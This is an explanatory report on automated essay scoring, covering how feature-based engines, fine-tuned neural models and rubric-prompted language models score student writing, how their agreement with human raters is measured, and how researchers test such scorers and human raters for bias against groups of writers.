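# Bias and gaming in automated scoring of student writing

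## How do computers score student writing?

Automated essay scoring is the use of a computer program to score student writing. Ellis Page, an educational psychologist at the University of Connecticut, began the first such project in December 1964, and commercial programs followed in the 1990s. The best documented of these is e-rater, which belongs to the Educational Testing Service (ETS). ETS is the American organisation that runs the TOEFL English test and the GRE graduate admissions test, and it has used e-rater since 1999. In the past few years, researchers have also tried general-purpose language models such as GPT-4 as graders.

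The main attraction of automated scoring is its lower cost, since reading essays takes far more labour than marking multiple-choice answers. The objections are nearly as old as the programs. A program does not understand an essay as a reader does, it may score some groups of writers lower than a human would, and students who learn which features it counts can add more of them.

Testing programmes combine machine and human scores in different ways. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) describes how ETS did so at the time. E-rater was the only grader on TOEFL practice tests, while on the real TOEFL its score counted alongside a human rater's. The GRE used check scoring, in which the machine score only confirmed a human score, and a second human read the essay if the two differed too much. Similar arrangements are still in use, and in Texas a program has scored most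 of the written answers on the state's school tests since late 2023.

### Scoring by human raters

Developers usually build a scoring program to reproduce the scores that human raters give. To produce those scores, a testing programme sets an essay question, called a prompt, and writes a rubric, which describes what an essay must do to earn each score, often from 1 to 6. Experienced readers choose sample papers to illustrate the levels. New raters study the rubric and the samples, and the programme certifies them before they score real essays, monitors them as they work and retrains those who stray from the standard. On high-stakes tests, two raters commonly read each essay. If their scores are equal or one point apart, the programme adds or averages them. If the gap is wider, a supervisor rereads the essay and settles the score, a step called adjudication. Large tests produce many essays;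 by Zhang's figures, more than 655,000 people took the GRE in 2012, and each wrote two.

Trained raters still often disagree. In *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, the writing scholar Les Perelman (2024) tabulated scores from tests in six American states. On scales of four to six points, two readers gave an essay exactly the same score between 59 and 76 per cent of the time. Some of this disagreement is chance, but Zhang also lists systematic errors. Some raters score everybody low, a tendency known as severity. Others let one strong impression affect their whole judgement, avoid the ends of the scale, change their standard over the months, or apply a stereotype about a group of students. A program trained on such scores can learn these habits too.

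### Feature-based engines

A feature-based engine measures chosen properties of a text and weights them to predict a human score. Page explained the idea with two invented words in the 1967 paper *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. A "trin" is an intrinsic quality that a human judge cares about, such as apt word choice. A "prox" is an approximation that a computer can count, such as the proportion of uncommon words. According to *Approaches to the Computerized Assessment of Free Text Responses*, word count stood in for fluency, and variation in word length for diction.

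Page's team had at least four teachers judge each of 272 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program took 30 measurements from each, including the number of commas, prepositions and spelling errors. The team then combined these measurements using multiple regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that most closely predict the teachers' judgements. The resulting scores had a correlation of .71 with those judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The best single predictors were the variation in word length (.53) and the average word length (.51).

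As a test, Page derived the weights from one set of essays and used them to score 138 essays by other students. Under the heading "Which one is the computer?", the paper lists the correlations among the scores given by four teachers and the computer. They range from .44 to .61, and the table doesn't reveal which scores are the computer's.

Page acknowledged that the program largely ignored word order, so shuffling an essay's sentences would have changed almost none of the measurements. Yet the same 30 measurements predicted teachers' ratings of creativity (.71) about as well as their ratings of ideas (.72) or mechanics (.69). Commas and long words don't measure creativity directly, so the prediction presumably worked because, in ordinary school essays, the students who used longer and more varied words were also the ones teachers found creative. Such a program stays accurate only as long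 as these correlations hold.

Later engines used the same method with different measurements. Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007) describe the usual procedure in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*. Human readers score up to several hundred essays, the program finds the features and weights that best predict those scores, and the developers check the result on a second sample before using it to score new essays. IntelliMetric, a commercial rival of e-rater, used about 400 features that its maker did not disclose. The first e-rater computed about 60 and kept 8 to 12 of them for each essay question, so a feature could affect scores on one question but not on another.

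For version 2 of e-rater, ETS settled on one short list. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe ten features:

| Feature | What the program computes |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics (three features) | Rate of errors of each type per word of the essay |
| Style | Rate of repetitious words, passive sentences, and very long or very short sentences |
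| Organization | How many parts of a five-paragraph essay are present: introduction, three main points with support, conclusion |
| Development | Average length of those parts |
| Vocabulary | How rare the words are in general English |
| Word length | Average number of characters per word |
| Topic vocabulary, nearest level | The score level whose past essays most resemble this one in their words |
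| Topic vocabulary, top level | How closely the words resemble those of top-scoring essays |

The program flags as an "error" here any pair of neighbouring words or parts of speech that occurs much less often than predicted from the large body of edited text it learned from.

To compute a score, the program first converts each measurement to the number of standard deviations above or below the average essay, so that error rates and word lengths are in the same units. It then multiplies each result by the feature's weight, adds the products, and converts the total to the human raters' scale. The following essay is invented, with the ten features grouped into five and the weights chosen for easy arithmetic. A minus sign means worse than average.

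| Feature group | Weight | This essay | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | 0.30 | +1.0 | +0.30 |
| Development | 0.20 | +0.5 | +0.10 |
| Freedom from errors and style faults | 0.25 | −0.8 | −0.20 |
| Vocabulary and word length | 0.10 | +1.0 | +0.10 |
| Topic vocabulary | 0.15 | +0.4 | +0.06 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | | **+0.36** |

Suppose the totals for all the training essays average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the human scores average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2. This essay's total of 0.36 is 0.36 ÷ 0.6 = 0.6 standard deviations above the average. On the human scale, that is 3.5 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 4.22, which rounds to 4. If the writer had made only an average number of errors, the total would have been 0.56 and the score 4.62, which rounds to 5.

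In the models that Attali and Burstein fitted to more than 25,000 real essays, organization and development carried the most weight, and the two topic-vocabulary features together averaged 15 per cent. One set of weights for a whole testing programme did about as well as separate weights for each question, as one would expect if the score depends much more on form than on content.

The weights that best predict human scores can differ greatly from those writing teachers would choose. Ben-Simon and Bennett compared the two on eighth-grade essays from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US government survey of school achievement. Their version of e-rater added essay length and word repetition, for twelve features in all, and fixed the weight of length at 30 per cent, a common default at the time. For one essay question, regression put 43 per cent of the weight on grammar, usage,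 mechanics and style, and only 20 per cent on organization, development and topic vocabulary. Two committees of writing experts, who chose weights before seeing how the program measured writing, put 13 and 16 per cent on errors and style, 65 and 71 per cent on organization, development and topic, and 11 and 4 per cent on length. The experts also complained that the program credited only the five-paragraph plan and missed metaphor, personal voice and sense of audience.

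### Neural models fine-tuned on scored essays

Developers who use a neural language model don't have to choose features. The model is a large network of adjustable numbers that has already learned, from a lot of text, to predict missing or following words. To turn it into an essay scorer, developers feed it an essay that humans have scored and compare the number it outputs with the human score. An algorithm then adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. This process, called fine-tuning, repeats over hundreds or thousands of essays. Google's BERT, released in 2018, has been a common starting point. Researchers now fine-tune larger models as well, often with a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original network unchanged.

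A committee of teachers can inspect e-rater's features and object to them, as the committees in Ben-Simon and Bennett's study did, but a neural network has billions of adjustable numbers and no list of feature weights to review. Like a feature-based engine, a fine-tuned model learns to predict the score that a human would give. Both will use any pattern in the training essays that improves the prediction, whether or not it is part of the construct, the ability that the test is supposed to measure.

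### General language models given a rubric

A general language model can score an essay without being trained on scored essays from that test. The user writes grading instructions (a prompt) that contain the rubric and the scale, adds the essay, and asks for a number. The model continues this text with likely next words, and the number among them is the score.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested two sets of grading instructions on 24,728 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, taken from the public ASAP 2.0 collection. The short instructions told the model to act as an expert grader and score each essay from 1 to 6. The long ones added the full rubric, which runs from "clear and consistent mastery" for a 6 down to "pervasive errors" for a 1.

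The model did not see how human raters had scored other essays, with or without the full rubric. It relied on its general training to interpret phrases such as "outstanding critical thinking", and the rubric alone does not settle how strictly a particular test's raters apply them. As a result, models given the same full rubric and the same essays scored them differently. On average, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.05 points below the human raters, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.68 points below them. Without the rubric, the gaps were 0.39 and 1.47 points on a six-point scale.

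Users can give the model more detailed scoring instructions. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that adding examples and context to essay rubrics raised a GPT model's agreement with human raters in every comparison, and that the increase was significant in most. This is similar to training new raters with sample papers, except that it changes only the instructions and not the network.

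### Measuring agreement

The simplest check on a scorer is the share of essays to which it and a human give the same score. That figure treats a miss by one point like a miss by four, and it includes matches that happen by luck. Researchers therefore mostly report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here *O* is the number of essays that the human scored *i* and the machine scored *j*. *E* is the number that would fall in the same cell if both scorers had given out the same totals of 1s, 2s and so on, but had matched them to essays at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance is negative. Ten essays on a three-point scale are enough for an example:

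| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human 1** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Human 2** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **Human 3** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |

The machine and human scores match on six essays and differ by one point on four, so the top of the fraction is 4 × 1² = 4. The bottom uses the count expected by chance in each cell, which is the cell's row total times its column total, divided by ten. This gives 1.2 essays in each of the four cells that are one point off and 0.9 in each of the two cells that are two points off, so the bottom is 4 × 1.2 × 1² + 2 × 0.9 × 2² = 12. QWK is 1 − 4/12, or 0.67. If the totals stayed the same and six essays still matched, but the other four each got a 1 from one scorer and a 3 from the other, the top would be 4 × 2² = 16 and QWK would drop to −0.33.

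Values from 0.61 to 0.80 are commonly considered good agreement, and higher values very good. Perelman cites 0.70 as the accepted minimum for a scoring program.

QWK can be high even when exact matches are few. In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave the human score on only 53.9 per cent of mathematics answers but still reached a QWK of 0.808. QWK also tends to rise with the number of points on the scale, which makes comparisons between tests risky. Because it pools all writers, it cannot show that a program scores one group too low. For that, researchers need separate figures by group, such as the standardised mean difference. Attali and Burstein also warn that a program that only counted words could agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, though it would clearly not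 be a valid test of writing.

### Do machines match human raters?

In April 2012 Mark Shermis, then a dean at the University of Akron, and Ben Hamner presented a comparison, sponsored by the Hewlett Foundation, that drew wide press coverage. Nine vendors, including ETS and Pearson, trained their programs on eight sets of student papers from state tests and then used them to score papers the programs had not seen. Shermis and Hamner concluded that automated scoring could produce scores similar to human ones, and *Inside Higher Ed* ran the headline "A Win for the Robo-Readers". These are the QWK values Perelman compiled from their report. Set 2 has two rows because its readers scored ideas and style (2A) separately from grammar and spelling (2B).

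| Set | Two human readers | Median program | Range of programs | Where the official score came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.66–0.82 | Both readers combined |
| 2A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62–0.74 | First reader only |
| 2B | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.55–0.69 | First reader only |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.75 | Higher of the two |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.67–0.81 | Higher of the two |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.64–0.82 | Higher of the two |
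| 6 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.65–0.81 | Higher of the two |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58–0.84 | Both readers combined |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60–0.73 | Both readers combined |

At face value, the programs and the human scorers did about equally well, with the median program ahead in five rows and the humans in four. Perelman argues that the comparison is unsound. Much of the material was not essay writing. In five of the eight sets the papers averaged between 99 and 173 words, and the rubrics for sets 3 to 6 gave credit for understanding a passage but not for writing well. Shermis and Hamner also reported no tests of statistical significance. According to Perelman, Shermis later told the press that the major vendors had made leaving out these tests a condition of taking part.

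Perelman's most technical objection is that the human column compares one reader with the other, while the program columns compare each program with the official score. Where the official score was the higher of the two readers' scores, a program could match it more often by learning to round up. For example, a paper on the border between 3 and 4 will often get one of each, which makes its official score 4. A human reader gained nothing from rounding up, because the study compared each reader only with the other.

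Set 2 does not have this problem, because the first reader's score was the official one and both the second reader and the programs had to match it. The second reader did better than every program on both scores, which is good evidence for Perelman's side, but it comes from a single essay question. Rounding up cannot explain the rest of the table, since the humans led in sets 3 and 4 despite it and the programs led in sets 1, 7 and 8 without it. In those three sets the official score combined two readers' scores. A combined score contains less random error than one reader's, so it is also easier to match. The 2012 figures do not show that the programs had caught up with human raters, and only set 2 provides good evidence that they had not.

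Results for general language models vary much more widely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*. Reported QWK values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, mostly above 0.30, and the studies' methods differed so much that the reviewers chose not to calculate an average. Most of the evidence concerns GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since surpassed. Kucia and colleagues tested open-weight models well short of the current best. Their top result was 0.60 on a collection where the models gave a single overall score, and 0.32 on another where the models had to score six traits separately. Llama's 405-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than the smaller 70-billion-parameter one.

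Fine-tuning has given steadier results. According to *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), Wang and Gayed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on TOEFL essays and reached 0.78, well ahead of GPT-4 with instructions alone. A later fine-tuned version of Google's open model Gemma reached 0.828 on the same collection. Both values are near the top of the range that pairs of human readers reached in 2012, although the collection holds only 480 essays on two questions. For French certification essays, *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found that automated scorers outperformed individual human raters on every measure. On a new set of essays, the human raters' performance dropped and the automated scorers' rose slightly.

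In the school study that included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached a very high QWK of 0.951 on mathematics answers, about level with the agreement between human scorers on that test. Mathematics answers leave a grader much less room for judgement than essays do, so the result is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 would score an argument. Even among essays and assignments, a good result may not carry over. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement was specific to the model, the grading instructions and the institution. A school therefore still has to test a language-model grader on its own students' essays, even if the grader achieved a high QWK elsewhere.

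## How can bias be told apart from a real difference in writing quality?

A lower average score for one group of students does not by itself show that the scorer is biased. Students who have had fewer writing lessons, or who are still learning English, may write weaker essays on average, and an accurate scorer will give those essays lower scores. The 1999 edition of the American professional standards for testing, which Kelly-Riley (2024) quotes in *Validity Inquiry of Race and Shared Evaluation Practices*, treats a gap in results as a reason to look for bias but not as proof of it.

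Some advantages are part of what a test measures. In *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017) give the example of an English test on which people whose first language uses the Roman alphabet do better. They consider this advantage fair because it is relevant to understanding English. A scorer is biased when it gives equally good writing different scores for a reason unrelated to what the test measures.

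Nobody can observe writing quality directly, so most tests of bias compare the machine's scores with human ones. Researchers look for a group gap, which is a difference between machine and human scores that varies with the writer's group. A program that scores everyone half a point below the human raters is harsh but has no group gap.

### The standardised mean difference

The most common check is the standardised mean difference (SMD), calculated separately for each group *g*:

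$$\text{SMD}_g = \frac{\bar{M}_g - \bar{H}_g}{s_g}$$

Here *M̄* is the group's average machine score, *H̄* is its average human score, and *s* is a standard deviation. Some researchers use the standard deviation of the human scores for *s*, and others pool the human and machine values. If a group averages 3.6 from human raters and 3.5 from the program, and the standard deviation is 1, then the SMD is −0.10.

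The usual limits come from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), by three ETS researchers, Williamson, Xi and Breyer. For all writers together, the SMD should be below 0.15 in either direction, according to Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (2023). The SMD limit for each group is stricter, at 0.10, as Johnson and McCaffrey report in their chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment* (2023). The 0.70 minimum for QWK also comes from the ETS framework, as does the rule that machine-human agreement should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans. The framework also recommends comparing groups on three other things, without setting numerical limits: how closely machine and human scores agree,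 how reliable the test scores are, and how well the machine scores predict an outside measure. In Johnson and McCaffrey's experience, people use the SMD most often.

An invented example shows why each group needs a separate figure. Suppose human and machine scores have the same average and a standard deviation of 1 point. The average squared disagreement expected by chance is then 2. If the actual average is 0.40, QWK is 1 − 0.40/2 = 0.80. Suppose the program then starts marking down one writer in ten by half a point, and that these writers otherwise resemble everyone else. Their average squared disagreement rises by 0.5² = 0.25, which adds only 0.025 to the average for all writers. The disagreement expected by chance also rises by 0.025, so QWK becomes 1 − 0.425/2.025 = 0.79. The overall SMD is about −0.05, well inside the limit, but the SMD for the affected group is −0.50, five times the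 limit.

A small SMD does not mean that individual scores are right, since errors in opposite directions cancel out. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question with an SMD of 0.01 and a QWK of 0.86 on which the program still predicted "true scores" badly. An answer's true score is the average it would get if every qualified rater scored it. Using the program's scores reduced the squared error in predicting true scores by only 25 per cent, compared with assigning everyone the average score.

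The SMD can also flag a program that has no information about the writer's group. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019) showed this in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, using 26,710 spoken English-test answers that human raters had scored from 1 to 4. The 4,452 speakers came in equal numbers from six first-language groups. The researchers built four artificial scoring programs, rescaled the human and machine scores so that each set had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then calculated the SMDs.

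| What the program used | Correlation with human scores | SMD, German speakers | SMD, Japanese speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human score plus a little random noise | 0.97 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Human score plus more noise | 0.83 | −0.13 | 0.11 |
| Random numbers | 0.00 | −0.78 | 0.63 |
| Speaker's home country and test country | 0.44 | 0.93 | −0.70 |

The program with more noise treated every language group alike, yet it exceeded the 0.10 limit for two of them. Human raters gave German speakers an average score of 3.35 and Japanese speakers 2.29. An inexact program tends to pull scores towards the overall average, which lowers the scores of a strong group and raises those of a weak one. When Loukina and colleagues drew a sample in which all six groups had the same distribution of human scores, the SMDs for the two noisy programs and the random one fell below 0.02.

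Such a program would still put German speakers at a disadvantage by lowering their average score from 3.35 to 3.16. To fix this, its developers would need to make it more accurate, especially for very good and very weak answers, rather than look for a fault in how it handles German accents.

Researchers can make a similar comparison with regression. They subtract the human score from the machine score to get the machine's error, then test whether the writer's group predicts that error. This handles several groups at once and can adjust for other factors, such as which question the student answered. Without such adjustments, the regression has the same weakness as the SMD when the groups' average scores differ.

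### Comparing writers with the same human score

An obvious way to check for bias is to compare only writers who received the same human score, but random error in the human scores can make a fair program look biased. In this comparison, the program appears biased if it gives one group lower scores than another group with the same human score.

In a second invented example, human scores have a reliability of 0.8 within each group. This means that 80 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between essays and the rest is chance. One group averages 3.0 and the other 4.0. Take the writers in both groups who received 3.5, perhaps because one reader gave a 3 and the other a 4. In the lower-scoring group, 3.5 is an above-average result, and more of the writers who got it had lucky readers than unlucky ones. In the higher-scoring group, 3.5 is below average, and more of them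 were unlucky. The expected true score is the group's average plus 0.8 times the distance from it:

- First group: 3.0 + 0.8 × (3.5 − 3.0) = 3.4
- Second group: 4.0 + 0.8 × (3.5 − 4.0) = 3.6

A perfect program would give every essay its true score. Among writers with a human score of 3.5, it would therefore appear to favour the second group by 0.2 points. In general, the false gap is the unreliable share of the scores times the difference between the group averages, here 0.2 × 1.0. It always favours the higher-scoring group, so it looks like the bias that critics of automated scoring worry about. It could also hide a real bias against that group. The SMD avoids this problem here because the random errors in the human scores average out within each group, so both SMDs are zero.

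Johnson and McCaffrey propose two corrections, including errors-in-variables regression. Two raters must score some of the essays, so that researchers can estimate how much of the variation in human scores is error. The regression then removes the effect of that error before comparing groups.

They tried this on American middle-school students' answers to three questions about a reading passage. A simple program scored the answers by checking which pairs of adjacent letters each one contained. On the first two questions, the largest gaps between racial groups were only about 0.05 and 0.06 points. Their other correction found both results statistically significant, which can easily happen with about 18,500 answers to each question. The third question asked students to argue which of two positions was more persuasive, and was scored on a four-point scale. Compared with the human raters, the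 program favoured Asian students over American Indian and Alaska Native students by 0.22 points. Its overall QWK on that question was 0.71, just above the usual minimum.

The researchers then looked for the letter pairs responsible. Four of the top five occurred in words from the question, such as "two" and "persuasive", which Asian students repeated more often. Asian students' answers also contained more distinct letter pairs, 127 on average compared with 82, and this alone contributed about 0.07 points. Statistics cannot show whether repeating the question's words is part of a good answer, so Johnson and McCaffrey leave that judgment to experts in the subject.

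Small groups make all these estimates uncertain. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) proposes a test designed to work better with small samples.

Testing organisations have long checked their questions by matching students of equal ability from different groups, a method called differential item functioning (DIF) analysis. A question shows DIF if the matched students perform differently on it depending on their group. In the common Mantel-Haenszel version, analysts sort students by total test score and, at each level, compare the two groups' odds of answering the question correctly. If the odds differ consistently, experts review the question. The method can detect a question that favours one group more than the rest of the test does, but not a bias that affects every question equally, because the total score used for matching contains the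 same bias.

A related method, differential feature functioning, applies the idea to the features inside a scoring program. An analyst might compare grammar-error rates among writers with the same score but different first languages. Madnani and colleagues built this check into a free tool for developers. It can help locate the source of a gap between groups, but Johnson and McCaffrey show that it can miss the bias if two features understate a group's ability by the same amount and the analyst matches writers on the machine score.

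### Competing definitions of fairness

These tests can disagree because they rest on different definitions of a fair score. Johnson and McCaffrey describe three that are common in research on machine learning:

- **Independence:** all groups get the same distribution of machine scores.
- **Separation:** among writers with the same true score, the machine score does not depend on group.
- **Sufficiency:** among writers with the same machine score, the true score does not depend on group.

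They reject independence for testing because it would require equal results even when one group wrote better essays. They consider the other two reasonable, but an imperfect program usually cannot satisfy both. Suppose a program's scores are true scores plus random error, with a reliability of 0.8, and the two groups' true averages are again 3.0 and 4.0. The program treats equally good writers alike, so it satisfies separation. Yet by the same arithmetic as before, writers who score 3.5 have an expected true score of 3.4 in the first group and 3.6 in the second. A college that relied on the score would underestimate the second group, so the program fails sufficiency.

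Loukina and colleagues compared three definitions that are easier to measure. Overall accuracy measures whether the machine's errors are equally large for every group. A program could pass even if it overscored one group and underscored another by the same amount. Overall score difference, much like the SMD, measures whether the machine scores a group higher or lower on average than humans do. Conditional score difference makes the same comparison among people with equal human scores.

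Their artificial programs show how misleading a single definition can be. One program used only country information. It predicted each group's average well but ignored everything the speaker said. In raw points, first language explained 0.2 per cent of the variation in its errors, compared with 1.2 per cent for the nearly perfect program. After the researchers allowed for human scores, first language explained 20.7 per cent of the variation for the country-based program and had no significant effect for the nearly perfect one.

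The definitions also conflicted for a realistic speech-scoring engine. When the engine used all 77 features, first language explained 1.7 per cent of the variation in errors overall and 6.2 per cent after allowing for human scores (the conditional figure). Training a separate model for each language removed the overall difference but raised the conditional figure to 13.5 per cent. Keeping only the 34 features least related to first language cut the conditional figure to 3.0 per cent, but raised the overall figure to 4.5 per cent and lowered the correlation with human scores from 0.71 to 0.67.

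The conditional results need some caution because Loukina and colleagues matched speakers on a human score, usually from a single rater, and Johnson and McCaffrey warn that this kind of regression can wrongly flag a fair program. The artificial programs avoided this problem because they started from the recorded human score itself. In the real data, two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.66, which is an estimate of their reliability. The last column below uses it to give a rough estimate of the gap a perfectly fair program would have shown, calculated for this report as (1 − 0.66) times the difference in average human scores. The other figures are from Loukina and colleagues. All gaps are in points relative to Spanish speakers, whose average was 2.92.

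| First language | Average human score | Overall gap | Gap at the same human score | False gap expected from matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.35 | −0.11 | +0.16 | +0.15 |
| Arabic | 2.74 | +0.06 | not significant | −0.06 |
| Korean | 2.63 | +0.06 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Chinese | 2.60 | +0.09 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Japanese | 2.29 | not significant | −0.33 | −0.21 |

Random error in the human scores could account for nearly all of the apparent advantage of German speakers and disadvantage of Korean and Chinese speakers, but only about two-thirds of the gap for Japanese speakers. Japanese was also the only language for which the engine exceeded the SMD limit, with an SMD of −0.26. The estimate is rough because it assumes equal reliability in every group and a more accurate program than the real one. Even so, the evidence of a real gap is much stronger for Japanese speakers than for the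 others.

### The 2026 testing standards

Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, combine fairness checks with tests of whether a program's scores are consistent and meaningful. Their protocol has five steps:

1. Score two halves of each essay separately and see whether the scores agree.
2. Add a few typing errors, which should hardly change the score.
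3. Compare the program's scores with human scores on new essays.
4. Damage the essays more seriously, which should lower the scores.
5. Compare accuracy and average error across groups.

They also recommend looking at combinations of characteristics, such as girls who speak Spanish and are learning English, because a program might score girls and Spanish speakers fairly on average but score Spanish-speaking girls unfairly.

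To demonstrate the protocol, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to rate 12,976 public school essays as high or low. Inserting ten random letters into each essay moved 8.9 per cent of the test essays from high to low, and inserting fifty moved 22.6 per cent. The share of essays whose rating changed is a more useful figure than Yule's Q, their measure of association, which was above 0.99 both times and so did not distinguish a small disturbance from a large one.

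Debelak and Ziegler compared eight essay questions rather than groups of students because the data did not include race, sex or first language. The program's rating matched the human rating on between 73.0 and 92.4 per cent of new essays, depending on the question. For one question, the share of essays the program rated high was 12.2 percentage points above the share humans rated high. They present the comparison as an illustration of the method, not as evidence about fairness to students.

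The protocol gives schools and developers a practical checklist, and Debelak and Ziegler have published code for it, but it does not resolve the conflict between definitions. Its main fairness criteria are equal accuracy and an average error near zero, and Loukina and colleagues' artificial programs show that a program that does not use group membership can fail both. One of the protocol's further checks matches writers on their observed human scores, which creates the false gap described above. Debelak and Ziegler explain separation and sufficiency but do not test for them, because the available tests need extra statistical assumptions. They also set no numerical limit for an acceptable group gap.

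### Bias in the human scores

All the comparisons so far assume that the human scores are fair. If raters mark down essays written in a dialect and a scoring program learns to do the same, their scores will agree and the program will pass the comparison. Correcting for reliability does not help, because it removes only random error. The true score is an average over all possible raters, so it includes any prejudice that most of them share. Johnson and McCaffrey therefore say that testing programmes must check their human raters for bias before using their scores to judge a machine.

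Madnani and colleagues cite research that lists tiredness, inexperience and raters' own language backgrounds as further sources of rater error. A name or handwriting can also suggest who the writer is. Testing programmes can remove both clues by hiding names and having students type their essays, but dialect remains in the text.

Kelly-Riley studied human raters at Washington State University after a Black student asked whether Black students failed the university's writing assessment more often. The assessment had a timed essay and a portfolio of course papers, and students rated "Needs Work" had to take extra instruction. In 2004–05, 47.1 per cent of Black students and 31.5 per cent of white students received that rating on the timed essay. After the final review of the whole portfolio, the figures were 20.0 and 10.7 per cent. Like gaps in machine scores, these gaps do not show whether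 the scoring was biased.

Kelly-Riley then had 33 raters score writing from 250 portfolios, fifty from each of five racial groups. They rated each piece on qualities such as focus and grammar, and recorded their impressions of the writer. Among 150 timed essays, the writer's race did not significantly predict the quality score. Raters' impressions of the writer's intelligence and comfort with writing accounted for 60.9 per cent of the variation in quality scores, almost as much as focus, mechanics and support for the argument (61.6 per cent). For 300 course papers, impressions of the writer accounted for 64.1 per cent.

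These results are weak evidence in either direction. The raters formed their impressions from the same essays that they scored, so a good essay may have made its writer seem intelligent. The finding on race is also less reassuring than it looks. Kelly-Riley coded the five groups as 1 to 5, from American Indian to white. If that code was entered in the regression as a single quantity, the analysis could detect only a steady rise or fall in scores along an arbitrary order. And without an independent measure of quality, neither a link between race and scores nor the lack of one shows whether raters treated equally good essays equally.

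### Rewriting the same essay

Researchers can test for bias without using human scores as the standard by changing the language of an essay while keeping its content the same. For example, they might rewrite a standard English essay with features of African American English and have the same program score both versions. If only the dialect changed, any difference in scores is the effect of dialect on that program. Real differences between groups of students cannot explain it, because both versions make the same argument.

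Researchers used this method on human raters before they used it on machines. Kelly-Riley describes a 1978 experiment in which Piche and colleagues inserted features of African American English into a piece of writing and asked teachers to rate it. Rubin and Williams-James used a similar design in 1997, with features meant to suggest writers of different nationalities. Researchers can test the effect of a name the same way, by changing only the name on the essay.

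The result depends on the quality of the rewriting, because a careless version may also be longer, less clear or less natural, and any of these could change the score. Kelly-Riley used real student work, whereas the earlier experiments had used texts that the researchers altered or wrote themselves. If the rubric rewards standard English grammar, a lower score for the dialect version may be what the rubric requires, and the dispute is then about whether the test should measure standard grammar.

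A rewriting experiment also does not show how many points real students lose. A program might take half a point off an essay with twenty added dialect features, but few students may use that many. To estimate the effect on students' scores, researchers would need to know how often these features appear in their own essays.

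## What did earlier scoring engines do to the scores of different groups?

Between 1999 and 2018, several researchers compared the scores that feature-based engines and human raters gave to the same test essays. The average scores were close for most groups. The largest exception was writers from mainland China, whose GRE essays received much higher scores from e-rater than from human raters. E-rater also scored African American writers somewhat lower than humans did on one of the GRE's two essays. Most of these studies come from the organisations that run the tests, which have both the essays and the information about who wrote them. All the studies used the human score as the standard, so they could not detect any bias that the human and automated scores shared.

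### First languages on an English test

Burstein and Chodorow (1999), in *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers*, tested an early version of e-rater on 1,138 essays from ETS's Test of Written English. Most of the writers spoke Arabic, Chinese or Spanish as their first language. The program had learned from 255 other essays on each of the two questions. These are the average scores on the six-point scale:

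| First language | Human, question 1 | E-rater, question 1 | Gap | Human, question 2 | E-rater, question 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.83 | 3.67 | −0.16 | 3.85 | 3.70 | −0.15 |
| Chinese | 4.09 | 4.12 | +0.03 | 3.92 | 4.04 | +0.12 |
| Spanish | 3.96 | 3.70 | −0.26 | 4.07 | 3.69 | −0.38 |
| English, born in the US | 4.96 | 4.93 | −0.03 | 4.83 | 4.95 | +0.12 |
| English, born elsewhere | 4.31 | 4.51 | +0.20 | 4.68 | 4.60 | −0.08 |

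Over all the essays, e-rater scored 0.08 or 0.09 points lower than the human readers, so a gap of that size for any one group reflects only e-rater's general severity. It scored Spanish speakers lower by about another 0.2 points on the first question and 0.3 on the second. On the second question, the human readers ranked Spanish speakers above Chinese speakers, but e-rater ranked them below.

The human readers scored Spanish and Arabic speakers below the overall average, and e-rater scored them even lower. Imprecision does not explain these losses, since it would have raised the scores of groups below the average.

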